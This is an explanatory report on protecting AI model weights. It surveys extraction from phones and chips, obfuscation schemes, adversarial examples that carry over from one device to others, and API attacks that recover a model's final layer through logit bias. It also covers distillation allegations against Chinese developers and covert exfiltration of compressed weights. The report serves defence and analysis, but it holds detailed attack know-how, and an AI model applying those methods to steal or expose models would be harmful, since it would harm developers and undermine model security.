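Owners have time with a device that an intruder in a data centre would rarely have. They can disconnect it, install their own software, open the case, and buy another if it breaks. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who study a model on their own phone more realistic than attackers who interfere with a stranger's. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) ranks physical attacks by how deeply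 they reach into the hardware. The deepest attacks involve opening a chip, which usually takes a specialised laboratory and may destroy several devices before it works, but those devices are easy to replace when any shop sells them.

Frontier models are far too large for a phone, so theft from devices mostly concerns smaller ones. According to *FlexServe* (2026), app developers can further train small released models such as Llama and Gemma for tasks like financial analysis. Since anyone can download the original model, the valuable part is the developer's extra training.

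### Why encryption leaves a gap

An app can keep its model encrypted in the phone's storage, which protects the file from someone who only copies it. But to run the model, the app has to decrypt the weights into memory, so both the key and the decrypted weights are on a device that the phone's owner controls.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that stored models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41 per cent) did not encrypt their models at all, so anyone who unpacked the app could get the weights.

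The researchers then tried 82 protected apps. They got the AI feature to run in only 29, partly because some apps required a local phone number or bank account. From those 29 they recovered 18 models, which is 62 per cent, although the paper gives 66. They did not choose all the apps at random, so this rate cannot be generalised to all protected apps. They also deliberately used a simple method, and a more skilled attacker might have recovered some of the other 11.

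Extra layers of encryption did not help much. One loan app encrypted its models individually and then encrypted the bundle containing them, but the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory. They also found that 347 apps used the same models as the 18 they had opened, because companies such as SenseTime sell one face-recognition model to many app makers. An attacker can therefore extract a bank's model from another company's photo-filter app, even if the bank protects its own app carefully.

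Other researchers have tried to disguise the weights even while the model runs. Huang and colleagues describe one such tool, DynaMO. With it, the share of weights that an attacker could extract fell from 98.76 to 52.52 per cent, but memory use rose by 28.1 per cent. A disguised model still has to give the right answers, so the information needed to undo the disguise has to be somewhere on the phone.

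### What newer devices contain

The most recent large count covers the models Apple builds into its operating systems. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files from iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs, most of them from current systems such as iOS 26. It found readable weights in 368 files, or 32 per cent.

That figure could be too low or too high. For compiled models, the researchers looked for weights stored as 32-bit numbers, so they could have missed readable weights in more compact formats. They also say that 43 of the 281 blocks of weights they flagged contained only one repeated value in the part they sampled, which is weak evidence that these were weights. The 32 per cent cannot be compared with the 41 per cent from 2020, because one is a share of one company's files and the other is a share of apps from thousands of companies.

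Apple's models mostly do small jobs, such as sorting text messages or predicting when a battery will finish charging. A competitor would gain little from most of them, but someone trying to get past a filter could gain more. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) documents how researchers extracted and exploited the model in SafetyCore, an application that classifies content on Android phones.

There seems to be no comparable count for language models on phones. *TZ-LLM* (2025) cites an earlier study for its warning that most apps leave their models unprotected. Huang and colleagues report that research on phone models has concentrated on images. They also report that a team trying to add ownership marks to models rewrote them in 327 of 403 apps from Google's store, which indirectly suggests that many ordinary apps still leave their models accessible. The team failed on others partly because of unfamiliar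 decryption methods, so some developers make extraction harder.

### From one opened device to all the others

An attacker who has opened one phone has white-box access to its model. The attacker can use that access to alter an image slightly so that other phones with the same model misread it too. Researchers call this a cross-node attack, where a node is any device that runs the model.

Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible characters into text messages and changed the verdict of the Indian-English version of Apple's message filter in 13 of 20 cases. The same changes produced identical results in copies of the filter taken from iPhone software, iPad software and a test device. The sample was small, and the researchers did not test whether phones would deliver the messages differently.

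Two papers released in October 2026 by overlapping teams propose giving each device a slightly different version of the model. An image designed to fool one version may then not fool another.

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) presents a method called VeilNN. It inserts extra units whose contributions cancel out, so if one adds 2 to a later calculation, another subtracts 2. It then shifts the weights slightly, and it splits, adds and merges layers so that the versions of the model also differ in structure.

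*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes BMO, a method that changes a model's weights but not its structure. BMO treats the weights that feed each unit as an arrow and adds random noise to the arrow's direction while keeping its length the same. For example, a unit with the weights 3 and 4 has an arrow of length 5. BMO might change the weights to 3.25 and 3.80, which turns the arrow slightly but keeps its length at about 5. This is meant to defeat attacks that depend on the exact shape of the border between two answers. Ordinary images should be far enough from that border for the model to classify them as before.

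Both teams tested four types of image-recognition model: a simple layered network, AlexNet, ResNet and a vision transformer. Attacks on the other devices almost always worked when the devices held identical copies of a model. In one of the BMO tests, the success rate was 100 per cent before the defence was applied.

| | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped on average, at the recommended strength | 49.19% | 60.98% |
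| Attacks that succeed if the original model leaks | 80.03% | At least 54.01% |
| Average loss of accuracy on normal images | 3.29% | 1.08 points |
| Effect on running speed | No figure given | No figure given |

The BMO team's headline result is higher. Its defence stopped 68.68 per cent of attacks, while the best existing defence the team tested stopped 22.32 per cent. Training a model on hostile images is a common defence, but it stopped none of the cross-device attacks in either paper, because an attacker who has the trained model can design new images that get past it.

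BMO looks like the better of the two. It should not slow a model down, because the new version has the same number of weights in the same arrangement, whereas VeilNN probably does because it adds calculations. However, BMO's results are weaker on difficult images. In a further test using a strong attack, it stopped 62 to 90 per cent of attempts on handwritten digits but only 39 to 62 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. BMO also reduced accuracy on ImageNet by about 3 points, not 1. A company that relies on a camera to recognise faces or road signs would still have to plan for many successful attacks.

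This scheme makes the original model a more valuable target, since every version is a variation on it. The developer has to keep it off the devices and guard it on its own servers. Both teams recognise that an attacker might still reconstruct it from the versions. If the random changes are independent and average to zero, averaging n versions shrinks them by a factor of √n, so 100 versions would leave about a tenth of the original noise. BMO's versions would be easier to average because their weights line up. Recipients can exploit the same weakness when they combine marked copies of a model.

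Neither paper describes a trial on actual phones. App stores normally give every customer the same package, so a developer would have to deliver each version separately. That is feasible, since Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained AI software but no model, and so had to download one later. But the developer would also need to test many versions and track them through updates.

Different versions also do not prevent the theft itself. Each version has to work well for its owner, so it works equally well for a thief who wants to use or sell it.

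### Reading weights from a chip's signals

A thief may be able to recover the weights without access to the device's memory. When a chip multiplies an input by a weight, its power use and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on both numbers. Someone who knows the inputs can take many measurements and work out which weights best explain them. This kind of leak through the hardware's physical behaviour is called a physical side channel. Encrypting the stored file doesn't prevent it, because the chip still has to calculate with the unencrypted weights.

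*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) cites earlier experiments that used measurements to recover weights from small processors and from Nvidia's Jetson chips for edge devices. The paper studies the Edge TPU, a Google chip that speeds up AI models in small devices. Most defences against these measurements require changes to the chip or its built-in software, so they can't protect chips already in customers' hands.

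Their defence changes the model instead. The developer trains several versions of each layer so that any combination gives accurate answers, and adds a term to the training objective that makes the versions differ more. Two layers with three versions each give nine combinations. Each time the model runs, the device picks a version of each layer at random, so an attacker can no longer average thousands of measurements of the same weights.

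To test it, the researchers measured the chip's electromagnetic signals with one fixed input and with random inputs, then calculated how easily they could tell the two sets apart:

t = (difference between the average signals) / √(σ²_f/N_f + σ²_r/N_r)

Here σ² is the variation within each set, N is the number of measurements in it, and f and r stand for fixed and random. A score above 4.5 conventionally indicates a leak. Swapping versions increases the variation, which lowers the score.

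The result depended heavily on the layer. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the second layer's score fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's fell only from 155 to 152. The researchers attribute the small change to the first layer's direct use of the input, which the defence does not hide.

Pushing eight versions much further apart brought most of the second layer's scores below 4.5, while the first layer still peaked at 42. The improvement is smaller than it looks because this test used only 20,000 measurements, compared with 100,000 before. By the formula above, taking a fifth as many measurements lowers the score by a factor of √5 even if the protection is no better. The unprotected first layer would have scored about 69 on the smaller sample, so 69 is the fair comparison for 42.

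Adding more versions also brings diminishing returns. In the researchers' theory, the benefit grows with (V − 1)/V, where V is the number of versions. This fraction is one half with two versions and always stays below 1. In practice, the two most similar versions also became more alike as the number of versions increased.

The defence slows the model considerably, which matters for a product that has to respond quickly. The researchers protected just the first two layers of EfficientNet, a widely used image model. Its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, to 87.1 per cent, and its file grew by 4 per cent. But each image took 62.0 milliseconds instead of 19.5, or 3.17 times as long. A camera that records 30 images a second allows about 33 milliseconds for each, so the protected model could no longer keep up. Part of the delay arises because the Edge TPU cannot follow an instruction to choose one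 version, so for many layers it calculates the results of all of them and multiplies the unwanted ones by zero.

These scores measure whether information leaks, not whether an attacker can recover a complete model. A lower score means an attacker probably needs more measurements, but one who owns the device has time to take them. Kurian and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack on language models in edge devices.

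### Splitting a model inside the phone

Many phone processors have a protected area like those used for confidential computing in data centres, but it usually has little memory and no easy access to the fast chips that AI models need.

One solution is to split the work between the protected area and an ordinary graphics or AI chip. The protected area does the light calculations and leaves the chip the heavy ones, which multiply an input X by the weights W. It disguises the weights before sending them to the chip, then corrects the result the chip returns.

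The safest disguise would be to add a random number to every weight. The ordinary chip would then calculate X(W + R), where R is the set of random numbers, and the protected area would subtract XR to get XW. But calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so this saves the protected area no work. Practical schemes use disguises that require less computation, such as shuffling the columns of the weight table, multiplying each column by a secret number, or altering only a few entries.

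Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that these shortcuts leave much of the original pattern in the weights intact. Multiplying a column by 3 turns the weights 1 and 2 into 3 and 6, but the second is still twice the first. Shuffling moves the column without changing its weights. An attacker can compare the surviving pattern with the public model from which the developer started. With these clues and a small amount of data from querying the phone's model, the researchers built close imitations of models protected by earlier schemes.

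They tested this on two older models, BERT and ViT, and on versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The weakness affects at least three schemes published in 2025: ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. ArrowCloak's designers had broken earlier schemes and built ArrowCloak to resist the attack they had used, so its failure is a good reason to be cautious about the next repair.

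Zhou and colleagues propose such a repair, which also mixes the columns and disturbs the rows. On average, it reduced the imitation's accuracy to the level an attacker could reach without seeing the disguised weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack, not one redesigned to defeat it, and they do not claim it is secure in general. Their threat model also excludes physical side channels.

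The alternative is to run the whole model in the protected area, as the TZ-LLM system does, which avoids giving disguised weights to an ordinary chip. Huang and colleagues report that the user waits 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer for the first token and that the model then generates text 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly, which most people would hardly notice. Getting the system onto phones is harder, because the protected area must work with the phone's AI chip, and phone makers have not widely adopted a standard way for apps to use the two together.

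### One million devices

Even if each device is very well protected, the model may still be extracted from one of them when there are many. Suppose a company sells one million devices, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of having its model extracted over the product's life. The chance of at least one extraction is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. With ten million devices, it would be over 99.99 per cent. The calculation is the same as for LLaMA's 4,000 recipients, except that each copy is much safer and there are far more copies.

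The calculation assumes that devices fail independently. But a thief will look for the type of phone with the weakest protection, perhaps an old one that no longer receives security updates, and buy one. A method that works on that phone will probably work on every other phone of the same type. The risk therefore depends mostly on how many types of device carry the AI model and how weak the protection is on the least secure type.

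Suppose the company supports 20 types of phone. For each of 19 types, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone finds a way to extract the model, and for the other, an old type, the chance is 50 per cent. If these chances are independent, the chance that someone finds a way to extract the model from at least one type is 1 − 0.99¹⁹ × 0.5, or about 59 per cent. Without the old type it would be about 17 per cent, even if the company sold just as many phones in total.

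The types of phone are not fully independent either, because they share software. *FlexServe* notes that Android relies on the Linux kernel, which has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities. Developers have fixed many of these, and most would not help a thief reach a model, but a single serious flaw could expose the model on several types of phone at once. Shared flaws make the total risk harder to calculate, and it can be higher or lower than the figure that assumes independence. The company can at least leave the model off the weakest phones, but it has to do so before release, because phones that already have the model will keep their copies.

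## What repeated queries reveal: parameter extraction and distillation

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, people can't extract its weights from a device they own, but customers can still learn a lot about it by collecting enough of its outputs. Parameter extraction uses those outputs to calculate some of the model's weights. Distillation uses them to train a new model that copies the original's behaviour but has its own weights. Neither normally yields the full set of original weights, and the best-known extraction from commercial language models recovered only their final layer.

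### Recovering the final layer

Before producing each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. The smallest LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but it calculates all their scores from a list of only 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The final layer is a table of weights, W, that turns the hidden state into the scores.

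So the scores cannot vary freely. Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden width of 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A hidden state (a, b) then gives the scores a, b and a + b.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 | Score of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (1, 4) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (3, 5) | 3 | 5 | 8 |

An outsider sees only the scores, but can notice that the scores for C are those for A and B added together. Every other reply will also be some combination of A and B. If each reply's three scores are treated as coordinates in three-dimensional space, all the points lie on one plane, which has two dimensions because the hidden state has two numbers. In a real model with a hidden width of h, an outsider can find at most h independent replies, and can learn h by counting them.

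Two teams discovered this weakness independently and published it in March 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) first tested its method on six open models and found the width of five to within one dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of the official 768, and further checks showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. OpenAI then gave the team permission to test five of its commercial models.

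| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers recovered the final layer only for ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights. They also withheld the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. Withholding them achieved little, because the other team's paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000 in queries.

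The method recovers W multiplied by an unknown table of h × h numbers, rather than an exact copy of W. Doubling all the toy model's hidden numbers and halving all its final weights, for example, would leave its scores unchanged, so an attacker can't tell from the scores which version is real. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for the usual design of language model, nobody can determine W exactly from the scores.

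The final layer is also a small part of the model. In the largest LLaMA it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million of the model's 65 billion (0.4 per cent). Earlier layers are much harder to extract because the model applies nonlinear operations between them, so its outputs are no longer linear combinations of what went in. Researchers had previously recovered entire networks through queries, but only small ones of a simpler type. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the final layer of a large language model, and no immediate practical harm from its extraction. But the width gives a competitor a clue to the model's total size, and knowledge of the layer might help with other attacks.

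Two ordinary API features made the attack cheap. One returned the scores of the most likely tokens, and the other, called logit bias, allowed customers to make chosen tokens more or less likely. Together they let an outsider work out the scores the API did not show. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them.

Banning queries that use both features makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it. Removing logit bias altogether would stop the attack, but some customers use it to keep a model's answers within a required format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would still block the attack and would serve some of these customers. A developer can also disguise the model's width by adding fake dimensions to the final layer. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 numbers wide this way, with little effect on its answers.

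### Training on another model's answers

Carlini and colleagues left open whether extraction was a greater threat than the distillation that query access already allowed. Distillation does not require a weakness in the API. A developer sends the source model many prompts and trains its own model to give similar answers. The new model can have a different number of layers and a different vocabulary. Many sets of weights can produce similar answers, and the training does not steer the new model towards the original set.

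Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Competitors can use the source model in other ways too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes prompts in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. DeepSeek could then train its own model to earn high grades. In other prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such text is valuable because it shows a method that the new model may be able to apply to other problems. This is partly why many developers hide their models' reasoning.

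Researchers distinguish a copy's accuracy, which means performing as well as the source model on certain tasks, from its fidelity, which means giving the same output as the source for every input. A company that wants a good coding model needs only accuracy on coding.

There is little public evidence on either. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But these companies also do their own research and training, so similar test scores can't show where an ability came from. A proper test would train the same model with and without the distilled answers, and only the accused companies have the data to do this. Anthropic's February post counts the exchanges but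 doesn't measure the models trained on them.

A distilled model is more likely to get ahead of the models it copies if it learns from several sources and then improves through trial and error, with another model as the grader. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that Chinese companies "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", which would be a reasonable expectation if their models only imitated one source.

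Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of their source. This is plausible, since someone collecting answers about coding has no reason to collect refusals. However, the developer of the new model can add safeguards.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged that six companies had taken billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and listed the models each company had used.

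| Company | Alleged period | Models it allegedly used | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning and specialised skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer service in Qwen |
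| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and coding in M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 variants | Coding and agentic tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud platforms, aggregators that strip details about the user, and grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". Their software switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies also said the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

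Anthropic's February post gives firmer numbers for three of the six. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It said it had traced the exchanges to these companies through IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

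Two days after the agencies' warning, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse it had disrupted since December. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi, and called Alibaba's campaign the largest.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the agencies' warning, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, the commerce ministry also called the claims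 groundless, defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

The only detailed reply from inside an accused company came from Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot. Xia was responding to Kratsios's earlier claim, made in July, that Moonshot had drawn on Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. According to a Chinese report on the exchange, 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Xia said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone, but it doesn't rule out a late round of training on those answers or earlier access to Fable. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’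 by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers also objected that nobody had produced evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

The evidence that some of these companies collected answers on a large scale is fairly strong. Anthropic has its own server logs, but it competes with the companies it accuses, used the same post to argue for export controls on chips, and described its evidence without publishing records that outsiders could check. The agencies' official support strengthens the case, but they are not a fully independent source. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they cite industry disclosures, and they repeat the detail about MiniMax's 24-hour switch.

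Their list also contains mistakes, or at least loose wording. They date DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but include GPT-5 (released in August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released that September). They also include GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, but OpenAI had published its weights, so Moonshot could have run it without an OpenAI account.

The claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' work is much weaker. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens of answers would more likely have refined a model than built one. A small amount of well-chosen data can still improve a model considerably, so the volume alone doesn't establish how much the answers helped. The agencies also said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in their document that the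 state directed them. China's internet regulator has since begun investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over Anthropic's allegation that they sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. This suggests at least one part of the Chinese government takes some of Anthropic's claims seriously.

Both legitimate and malicious users can use distillation, so the technique alone is not enough to tell them apart. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its complaint is based on false accounts and broken terms of use. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American developers themselves face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers over training data.

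### How query access grows without a breach

These campaigns did not require anyone to break into a server, because each account had query access. Each campaign increased the number of answers that one organisation held, but a threat model that recorded only the kind of access would not have shown this change.

A limit on each account does little about this. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers would exceed. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Even with a limit of 100 queries a day per account, it could have sent two million a day and passed 16 million in just over a week. The network also mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so even its total traffic would not have looked uniform.

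Answers also accumulate over time. Closing an account stops new queries, but the customer keeps every answer it has stored and can pool them with other customers' answers. Similarly, someone who worked out a model's width in 2024 still knows it, regardless of what OpenAI and Google have since changed in their APIs.

Providers themselves widen access when they add features. When an API starts to report output scores, its customers move from query access to partial access. A distiller learns more from scores of 70 per cent for one token and 20 per cent for another than from the chosen token alone. A service that lets customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, also reveals something about its internals. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infer how the provider fine-tunes the model by tracking changes in the final layer.

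New products and prices also matter. A flat monthly subscription can make each query far cheaper than it is through the API, particularly when a team shares the subscription. Every cloud platform that offers the model is another place to open accounts. The people who approve such changes are usually thinking about sales, so the security team needs to hear of them before launch and ask what a customer could learn by combining the new feature with the old ones. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining output scores with an option that repeated the prompt, but customers could still combine scores with logit bias.

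### What the defences cost other customers

Rate limits slow distillation and force distillers to manage more accounts. They also restrict legitimate heavy users, such as companies that process millions of documents and researchers who test models at scale. A provider can instead count queries across all accounts, but it then has to keep and compare records of what everyone asks. Carlini and colleagues considered this kind of shared record as a defence against extraction and warn that it creates significant privacy risks.

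Identity checks address the fake accounts more directly. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and new companies are among the customers least able to produce a long business record, so some honest applicants will have to wait or go without access. Checking the buyer's identity also doesn't show who uses the subscription afterwards.

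Providers can reduce what each answer reveals by hiding output scores or the model's reasoning, but honest customers use that information to judge how certain a model is or to find its mistakes. Hiding it is also only partly effective, since DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to reconstruct its reasoning in the visible answer.

More controversially, the agencies recommend that providers subtly alter answers for suspected distillers without telling them. According to SecureWorld, the changes could include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of argument, or variations in style. Providers would tell safety researchers about such changes, but would first have to recognise which users were researchers.

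The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. There could be many such customers, because distillers are rare. As an invented example, suppose that a provider has one million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to distillers. If its detector flags 90 per cent of distillers and 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 900 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers. About 92 per cent of the people receiving altered answers would then have done nothing wrong. Even an accurate detector has this problem when it searches for a small group among many people.

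Secrecy would also work better against legitimate customers than against distillers. The agencies themselves say that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A hospital or a small software company probably doesn't, so it would be more likely to rely on the degraded answers. Visible measures, such as a tighter limit or a request for identification, would give distillers more warning, but a customer the provider had flagged by mistake could at least appeal.

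## Copying weights out of a compromised server

People who distil a model see only its answers. An intruder who takes over the server can read the weights, but still has to get a very large file out without anyone stopping the transfer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies this last step. It assumes that the attacker already controls the server and can read the unencrypted weights. It also assumes that the attacker is not in the building and so cannot carry the file out on a drive. Preventing that kind of theft is a matter for locks and guards, as it is on a customer's premises. The attacker must therefore send the weights over the network, where the defender checks that outgoing traffic looks like ordinary answers, and so has to hide them in those answers a little at a time.

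### How long the theft takes

Brown and colleagues estimate the time in days as

T = M × c / R

where M is the size of the weights in bits, c is the effect of compression, and R is the covert data rate, meaning the number of bits the attacker can send out each day while blending in. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the attack on any given day, the attacker finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T.

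The paper defines c as the multiplicative reduction in size, which is easy to misread. The formula multiplies M by c, so a 16-fold reduction means c = 1/16. Entering 16 would make compression appear to slow the theft 16-fold. The paper's estimates use 1/32.

Suppose a model takes up one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) and the attacker can send out 10¹¹ bits a day. The theft takes 80 days, or 5 days after 16-fold compression. If p, the daily chance that the theft is stopped, is 1 per cent, compression raises the chance of success from 0.99⁸⁰, about 45 per cent, to 0.99⁵, about 95 per cent.

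The covert rate matters as much as the size. Brown and colleagues calculate it from the amount of data each user receives, the number of accounts the attacker controls, and the share of the traffic that can carry hidden data. Their estimates are for a model with 1.8 trillion weights, roughly calibrated to GPT-4. The table uses their highest values for the attacker's accounts and share of traffic, so it shows the fastest theft their assumptions allow.

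| What an average user receives each day | Time at full size | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Sending each user one image a day makes the theft about 51 times faster, a larger speedup than the compression gives. A company that adds pictures or speech to a chatbot may therefore weaken the protection of its weights without changing the model or its permissions. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce other media, with a narrow connection between them. An intruder on the language model's server could then copy the weights out only at the rate for text.

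The weakest part of the calculation is p. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a more active attacker is probably easier to notice, but the formula doesn't account for this. They also leave out the computing needed to compress the weights on the compromised server, which might raise an alarm.

A fixed p also assumes that the defender knows how good its monitoring is. Suppose there is an even chance that the monitoring either cannot detect this kind of attack or catches 2 per cent of attacks each day. The average daily detection rate is still 1 per cent, but the 80-day theft now succeeds about 60 per cent of the time instead of 45 per cent. A defender who is unsure about its monitoring should therefore expect a higher risk of theft than the average detection rate suggests.

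### How small the weights can become

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, so the compressed model has to work quickly and well without further training. A thief can accept heavy damage from compression and repair the model later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this allows on two open Alibaba models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion weights.

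They replaced small groups of weights with the nearest match from a short list of patterns, then retrained the models to recover accuracy. They retrained the smaller model on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of what Alibaba had used to train it, and the larger on only 50 million. The accuracy figures come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Accuracy after recovery training |
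|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The repaired model's knowledge had survived in the compressed file and did not come from the recovery training. When the researchers gave the same training to random weights, the resulting model scored 25.6 per cent, no better than guessing.

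The paper describes the result at 1.15 bits per weight as 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is a 13.9-fold reduction. The correction makes little difference to the example above, where the theft would take 5.8 days instead of 5 and succeed about 94 per cent of the time.

The precision of the weights before compression makes a bigger difference. Companies often run their models at 8 or even 4 bits per weight, and compressing a 4-bit file to 1.15 bits per weight makes it only about 3.5 times smaller. If the terabyte in the example were a 4-bit file, the theft would take 23 days.

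The results for the larger model are much less alarming. It lost 22 points of accuracy at 11-fold compression, and at 3 bits per weight an existing method, AQLM, did just as well. But the larger model received a twentieth as much recovery training as the smaller one, so the experiment doesn't show whether it was harder to compress or just needed more of that training.

Brown and colleagues tested a 14-fold reduction of a small model and found little loss. They suggest that larger models may compress better. In their abstract, they describe reductions of up to 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs", but this is an extrapolation. They compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, and found that the reconstructed weights were on average very close to the originals, but they lacked the computing resources to fully evaluate what the reconstructed model could do. The small average error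 is encouraging for a thief, but a few badly damaged weights could matter more than the average.

RAND had already advised developers to assume something close to this, recommending in 2024 that they set limits as though the weights were at most a tenth the size of the file in memory, and preferably smaller still. RAND also warned that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities in some designs, in which case a thief would need even less time. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, treat a partial theft as far less valuable than a complete one.

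### Changes to the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the model. One was to retrain it to make its weights harder to compress. This made the compressed file only 3 to 10 per cent larger, which would lengthen a five-day theft to five and a half days at most.

Another defence was to rearrange the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. However, a calculation can largely undo the rearrangement. It took little compute on a single layer, but recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder, so the defence may still require some extra effort from a thief.

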